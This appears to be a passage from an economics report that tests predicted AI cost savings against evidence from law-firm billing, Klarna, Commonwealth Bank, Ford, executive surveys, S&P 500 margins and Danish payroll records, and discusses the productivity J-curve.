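The argument that legal services will get cheaper rests mainly on large clients, who know what they are buying and can take their work elsewhere. Human Resources Director, citing the Financial Times, reports that Goldman Sachs has asked law firms how much time AI saves them and expects to share in the benefit. Citigroup has begun asking firms to bid for work and to explain their AI savings when they bid. Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, expects "costs to come down significantly per transaction", by which he means the prices law firms charge. The economics blog Marginal Revolution welcomes the banks' campaign in *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026).

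Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its outside legal work out to tender by the end of 2026 and pay for it through arrangements such as fixed fees. Its general counsel, Eric Grossman, is still willing to pay large sums for the best lawyers' judgement, according to eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks* (2026).

Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving at first, but competition can later pass it to the client. If the firm in the example agreed to do the job for $1,000, it would keep the $90 saving and have a strong incentive to use AI well. At the next tender, rivals with the same system could bid $910, and the client would get the saving. Hourly billing gives the firm the opposite incentive, but professional rules don't require firms to bill by the hour. Bloomberg Law's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* notes that the Texas bar's ethics committee accepted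 subscription fees in February 2025.

Clients can also do the work themselves. Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* that 60% of the 100 UK law firms in an HSBC survey said clients were bringing more work in-house.

There is more evidence that clients are asking for discounts than that prices have fallen. 9fin, a financial news service, quotes a law firm partner who says AI savings come up in "almost every pitch", but describes the requests for discounts as early and hard to quantify. Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, had not seen a formal, firm-wide move away from hourly billing by September. She expects fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for complex work. That seems the most likely outcome, since bids for routine work are easier to compare and the work is less exposed to an opponent's tactics.

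Even if the banks get their discounts, we can't tell from the size of those discounts how much AI has saved. At a firm that spends 32% of its revenue on pay for people who bill their time, a 10% cut in fees leaves profit unchanged only if AI reduces that pay by about 31%, or by more once the cost of the AI is included. If AI reduces it by less, part of the discount comes out of the partners' profits.

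## Predicted savings checked against results

Few companies publish both a forecast of what AI will save them and a later result in the same units, so checking the forecasts means piecing together press releases, earnings calls and, in one case, an apology to staff. Surveys and payroll records cover many more firms but seldom include forecasts.

### Klarna's customer service assistant

In February 2024 Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced that its new AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna (2024) estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to the company's 2024 profit.

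The forecast comes to about $57,000 per agent, which is plausible either as an employee's pay and benefits or as a call centre's fee, so Klarna seems to have started from a cost. Klarna also reported in the press release that customers now resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, which could have misled a forecaster. Nine minutes saved on 2.3 million conversations is 345,000 hours a month, the working time of more than 2,100 people. But the figure of 700 agents implies that staff used to spend only about three minutes on each conversation. For the rest of the 11 minutes, the customer was probably waiting while the agent dealt with other chats.

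Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, put the cost of deploying the assistant at $2 million to $3 million, according to HubSpot's *What Klarna's AI Assistant Accomplished*. At the first month's pace, the assistant would handle about 28 million conversations a year, so even $3 million comes to only 11 cents per conversation, against a predicted gain of $1.45.

On Klarna's third-quarter 2025 earnings call, Siemiatkowski said the assistant could do the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. If the $60 million is the total since the assistant launched about 20 months earlier, it comes to $36 million a year, slightly less than Klarna had forecast. If it is a yearly figure, the saving was 50% more than the forecast.

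Both numbers are Klarna's own estimates of what it would otherwise have paid, and company accounts don't show avoided costs. In its 2026 results, Klarna reports a transaction margin of 54% of revenue outside the US and 23% in the US, but that margin depends heavily on credit losses and funding costs, so a saving on customer service is hard to identify from it.

Klarna relied on the assistant for too much of the work. It had laid off workers and paused hiring, and in 2025 it began recruiting human agents again. Siemiatkowski acknowledged to Bloomberg News that using the chatbot to cut costs had gone too far, according to an Associated Press article (Bussewitz, 2026). In the saving identity, the automated share, a, was too high. The original $40 million estimate may still have been about right, because it was based on chats the assistant was already handling.

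Klarna could make this saving because it had millions of similar, mostly simple requests, so the cost of building the system hardly mattered. The assistant also took over whole conversations, so Klarna needed fewer agents.

For tools that only make each agent faster, the best independent evidence is the study of support staff that Acemoglu used. Its 14% productivity gain means about 12% fewer hours per contact. If labour is 70% of a service department's costs, total costs fall by 8.6% before counting the cost of the AI. A current tool would probably do better than the older one in the study.

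### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call centre jobs after introducing an AI voicebot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. In August it withdrew the cuts. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that calls had risen, and that managers had resorted to overtime and put team leaders on the phones.

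The Finance Sector Union had taken the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Chief executive Matt Comyn said the bank had apologised to staff and would let them stay or take voluntary redundancy, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank also confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to call the jobs unnecessary.

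The bank's own figures should have raised doubts. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. If a call takes ten minutes, including the notes afterwards, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, or about nine people's weekly work. Even if calls hadn't risen, the bot would have justified only a fraction of the cuts, unless the calls it took were unusually long.

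The bot may well have taken 2,000 calls a week off the staff while customers made more than 2,000 extra calls. The bank measured the calls the bot handled, but staffing depends on the calls that remain. As at Klarna, *a* was too high. The bank didn't mistake a price for a cost, since it was counting its own employees.

### Ford's engineers and IBM's queries

Ford used automated systems for quality control and was disappointed by the results. In June 2026 it said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly believed that giving AI the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product (Illingworth, 2026, *The Work AI Handed Back*).

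According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), the 350 joined over three years and included promotions and people who had never worked for Ford, so "Ford rehires the people AI replaced" overstates the case. Ford also told the AP that AI had been an important part of its quality gains. In the same week as Poon's remarks, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's study of new-car quality for the first time in sixteen years.

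Ford's error was in v, the retained human work. Ford published no savings forecast, so the size of the error is unknown, but the cost of putting people back can be roughly estimated. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, an invented but generous figure, the 350 Ford put back cost $70 million a year. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, described the benefit from lower warranty and recall costs as "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. Not all of that can come from the engineers, but if the total were $300 million, they would pay for themselves by accounting for a quarter of it.

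Illingworth reports that IBM's human resources agent answers 94% of queries, while the company is tripling its graduate hiring. The agent's share of the work is probably smaller than 94%, because the queries left for people are probably the slow ones. If each of those takes ten times as long as a query the agent answers, the agent does 61% of the work, and if each takes thirty times as long, it does 34%. The extra graduates may not be working in HR, so their hiring doesn't show that the agent failed to save money.

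### How often companies reverse AI job cuts

Bussewitz notes that nobody knows how common such reversals are. The available surveys give high figures, some of them hard to believe. SHL, which sells employment tests, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the US and the UK, and 19.1% of the Americans said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. That would be about 30 million of the roughly 160 million employed Americans. Respondents may have counted a change of duties as replacement.

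The research firm Forrester reports that 55% of employers regret job cuts they made because of AI, according to Stan's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (2026). This regret could be over anything from a failed project to a few bad weeks. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites other studies in which roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers had rehired some or regretted it.

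Forrester also expects companies to quietly rehire for half of the layoffs, either offshore or at lower wages, so a lower payroll doesn't by itself confirm a forecast of AI savings. If a company replaces an employee who costs $83,200 a year with AI, finds that it still needs a person, and hires one abroad for $35,000, its payroll falls by $48,200. The company may credit AI with the saving, but it comes from paying someone less for the same work.

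Rehiring locally can cost more than the original saving. In SHL's survey, 51% of those who had been asked back wanted a substantial pay rise. Suppose the $83,200 employee is away for six months, gets three months' pay as severance and returns with a 10% pay rise. The firm saves $41,600 in pay and spends $20,800 on severance. The rise costs $8,320 a year, which uses up the remaining $20,800 in two and a half years.

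### McKinsey's customer care estimate, three years on

McKinsey's 2023 estimate for customer care was a productivity gain worth 30% to 45% of spending. Its latest annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough check. The survey asked companies that regularly use AI in a business function how it had changed that function's costs over the past 12 months. In service operations, which include customer care, 38% reported a fall, including 25% that reported a fall of 10% or less and only 7% that reported a fall of 20% or more.

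The 2023 estimate described what the technology could do once companies had adopted it fully, so the comparison is a little unfair. A single year's change also leaves out savings from earlier years. Still, an estimate of 30% or more looks very far from what most companies have seen.

Part of the gap depends on whether the predicted 30% to 45% applies to all spending or only to staff costs. If staff make up 70% of spending, applying it only to staff costs gives savings of 21% to 32% of the total. That is still well above 10%, so this choice explains less than half of the gap. The rest must come from the other terms or from slow adoption. With the invoice's values for v, k and f, a department that spends 70% of its budget on labour and shifts 30% of that labour to AI saves 9.7%, close to what companies commonly report.

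Job forecasts can be checked more directly, because McKinsey asked about them in both years. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who took part doesn't explain the difference. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has since risen to 39%.

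### What executives report

According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the McKinsey survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, while 80% said it had made them personally more productive.

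These two answers are compatible. An employee who saves an hour a day and spends it on a better presentation is more productive, but the company's wage bill stays the same and its revenue may too. However, the survey relies on respondents' impressions, and few middle managers could say how much of a company's profit comes from AI.

A larger and more careful survey finds even smaller effects. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their businesses. The survey ran between November 2025 and January 2026 through existing panels, three of them run by central banks. Staff verify US respondents' identities, and the US and UK panels don't pay participants, which discourages impostors.

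| Effect of AI on the firm | Past three years | Next three years, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Average change in employment | about 0 | −0.7% |
| Firms with no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Firms with no effect on employment | more than 90% | 63% |

The averages are approximate because executives chose from five ranges and the researchers assigned a number to each, such as 2.5% for a small increase. Low adoption alone can't explain much of the missing effect, since 69% of the firms use AI, but they may use it very little. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and the survey doesn't record how intensively their firms use it.

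The expected gain of 1.4% is modest compared with most forecasts, although slightly more than the labour productivity gain that Acemoglu's inputs imply over a decade. If labour is 31.7% of revenue, producing 1.4% more per worker lowers unit cost by about 0.4% of the price, before the firm pays for the AI.

Yotzov and colleagues show that executives in their panels predict their own sales and employment a year ahead quite well. The executives' expectations about AI may be less reliable because the subject is newer, and McKinsey's respondents predicted job cuts more than twice as often as they happened. Dividing the expected 0.7% fall in employment by the same factor would give 0.3%. This is only a rough guide, because McKinsey counted firms that cut jobs, while Yotzov and colleagues estimated how many jobs would go.

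Even so, the expected fall in employment over three years in the UK panel grew from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% by the winter. UK executives who expected cuts thought that about two thirds would come from hiring fewer people, which saves money slowly, as staff leave.

### Profit margins outside the technology giants

In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, concluded that AI had so far delivered no financial payoff to American companies outside technology, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). He compared profit margins at the seven largest technology companies with those at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Margins were near 30% at the seven and about 10% at the rest, as Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies* (2026) reports.

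From early 2023 to early 2026, profit margins at the Magnificent Seven rose from around 15% to 25%, while those at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 stayed around 10% (Fortune, 2026). *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) finds no sign of improvement in individual sectors either. Margins in consumer staples have stayed near 6%, and those in health care have halved since 2015.

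A flat margin rules out large savings that companies kept for themselves. If AI had cut the 493 companies' costs by 5% of revenue and prices hadn't changed, margins would have risen to about 15%. But Tunguz puts labour at about 12% of revenue for S&P 500 companies, so even a 5% cut in their labour costs would raise margins by only 0.6 points, which interest rates, tariffs or a bad quarter could easily hide. Margins could also stay flat despite much larger savings if competition forced companies to pass the savings on to customers.

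Slok's comparison also doesn't separate companies that use AI heavily from those that don't. The seven giants' rising margins don't show that AI saves its users money, because several of them sell AI or the computing behind it, and what they earn from it is a cost to the buyers.

### Danish payroll records

Tax records show what employers paid, without depending on what executives notice, as surveys of executives do. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of their earnings and hours. They worked in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. The records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

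Researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how earnings changed for people who adopted chatbots with how they changed for similar people who didn't, so that anything affecting both groups equally drops out. They found no effect on earnings or hours, even for daily users, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Total wages and employment also followed the same path at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use as at other workplaces.

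The 2% is a useful upper limit for estimating savings. If labour made up 34.5% of Danish employers' prices, as it does in the US industries that use AI most, even a 2% cut in payroll would have saved them only 0.7% of the price. Many of these employers had paid for training and their own chatbots, and those costs would have to be subtracted from the saving.

Workers did save time, and at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking AI output and writing rules for its use. Employers may well have got more or better work for the same pay, but Humlum and Vestergaard can't test that, because their data on firms' revenue end in 2022.

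The first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found minimal economic effects. In the update, adopters were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' on average. This faster growth benefits the workers and, if anything, raises their employers' costs.

Young workers' employment has fallen in Denmark's AI-exposed occupations, as it has in the US. Humlum and Vestergaard find that firms adopting chatbots didn't drive the fall in Denmark, although AI is a popular explanation for weak job markets. A forecaster who attributed the whole decline to AI would have counted savings that came from something else.

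The study's main limitation is that it covers chatbots in 2024, before companies used agents widely, so it doesn't measure what current systems save.

### Other reasons a saving goes missing

These results don't prove that forecasters mistook prices for costs, because a disappointing result can have several explanations. The firm behind the $1,000 invoice does 1,000 jobs a year. AI should save it $90,000, but the careless forecast is $500,000. The table shows what the firm's accounts would look like under several explanations for a saving below the forecast.

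| What happens | Total cost | Profit | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $930,000 | $70,000 | 7% |
| AI works as planned, prices unchanged | $840,000 | $160,000 | 16% |
| AI works, competition cuts the price to $910 | $840,000 | $70,000 | 7.7% |
| Slow adoption: staff use it on only a quarter of jobs | $930,000 | $70,000 | 7% |
| Poor quality: v is 0.75 instead of 0.3 | $930,000 | $70,000 | 7% |
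| Staff keep the saved time, payroll unchanged | $980,000 | $20,000 | 2% |
| AI works, the firm gets 20% more jobs | $1,002,000 | $198,000 | 16.5% |

Total cost falls by $90,000 in only two of these cases, so the correct forecast would usually look wrong as well. With slow adoption, the saving disappears because the firm still pays the full $30,000 for the system. The last row assumes that every cost except the system's grows with the number of jobs. Total cost then rises even though each job is cheaper, which is roughly what happened to Commonwealth Bank's workload. If competition lowers the price, an economist who looks at margins, as Slok does, would see almost no effect.

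Some gains never appear in the seller's accounts. If Klarna's customers save nine minutes per conversation, they save 345,000 hours a month in total. That time is worth something to them, but it adds to Klarna's revenue only if it brings in more business.

Readers can check the forecast itself to see whether the forecaster mistook a price for a cost. They can reject a forecast that saves $500 per job on a labour bill of $400 without seeing any results. Klarna's forecast passes that test because $57,000 per agent is a believable labour cost. Commonwealth Bank overestimated the work its bot had removed, and Ford underestimated the need for experienced people. None of the three companies seems to have applied an automation rate to the price its customers pay.

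McKinsey's customer care estimate comes closer because its base includes costs other than labour, but the base explains only part of the shortfall. The clearest errors are in forecasts that nobody can check yet. Merali's 20%, for example, covers ten years and exceeds the entire labour cost of the tasks involved.

### Costs first, gains later

Optimists answer that new technologies usually cost money before they make any. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms first spend on training, data and new procedures, which they mostly record as ordinary expenses, so measured productivity dips. It rises later, when the investment pays off. Economists now call this dip and later rise a productivity J-curve.

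The $30,000 system shows how the dip arises. It saves $120 per job before integration costs, so it pays for itself after 250 jobs, or three months. Suppose the firm also spends $300,000 cleaning up its data and retraining staff. In the first year it spends $330,000 and saves $120,000, a net loss of $210,000. The firm breaks even after 2,750 jobs, or almost three years, and from then on it saves $120,000 a year for as long as the system lasts.

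Evidence from Denmark fits the early part of that curve. Humlum and Vestergaard found widespread adoption and spending on training and oversight, but no effect yet on earnings or hours. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect gains about five times as large in the next three years as in the last three.

McKinsey's 2026 figures are less encouraging. The share of organisations scaling up AI beyond trials rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share reporting any effect on profit didn't change. The share of "high performers", which attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its impact significant, stayed at about 6%. Nearly three quarters of high performers have fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of other organisations, as the J-curve argument would predict. But the group has only 92 respondents, and well-run companies may simply be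 better at both redesigning work and making a profit.

In Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, Slok argues that a later rise may or may not come, depending on how much value AI creates. People can use a J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result for years, so its supporters need to say when the gains should arrive. Yotzov and colleagues provide one such date, since the executives they surveyed expect 1.4% higher productivity within three years. The researchers plan to repeat the survey twice a year, so they should be able to see by the end of 2028 whether this is happening.

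Some forecasts won't come true even with more time, however. Over time, a firm can spread its integration costs, reduce review and hand more tasks to AI, but the money it spends on materials and rent still isn't spent on labour.
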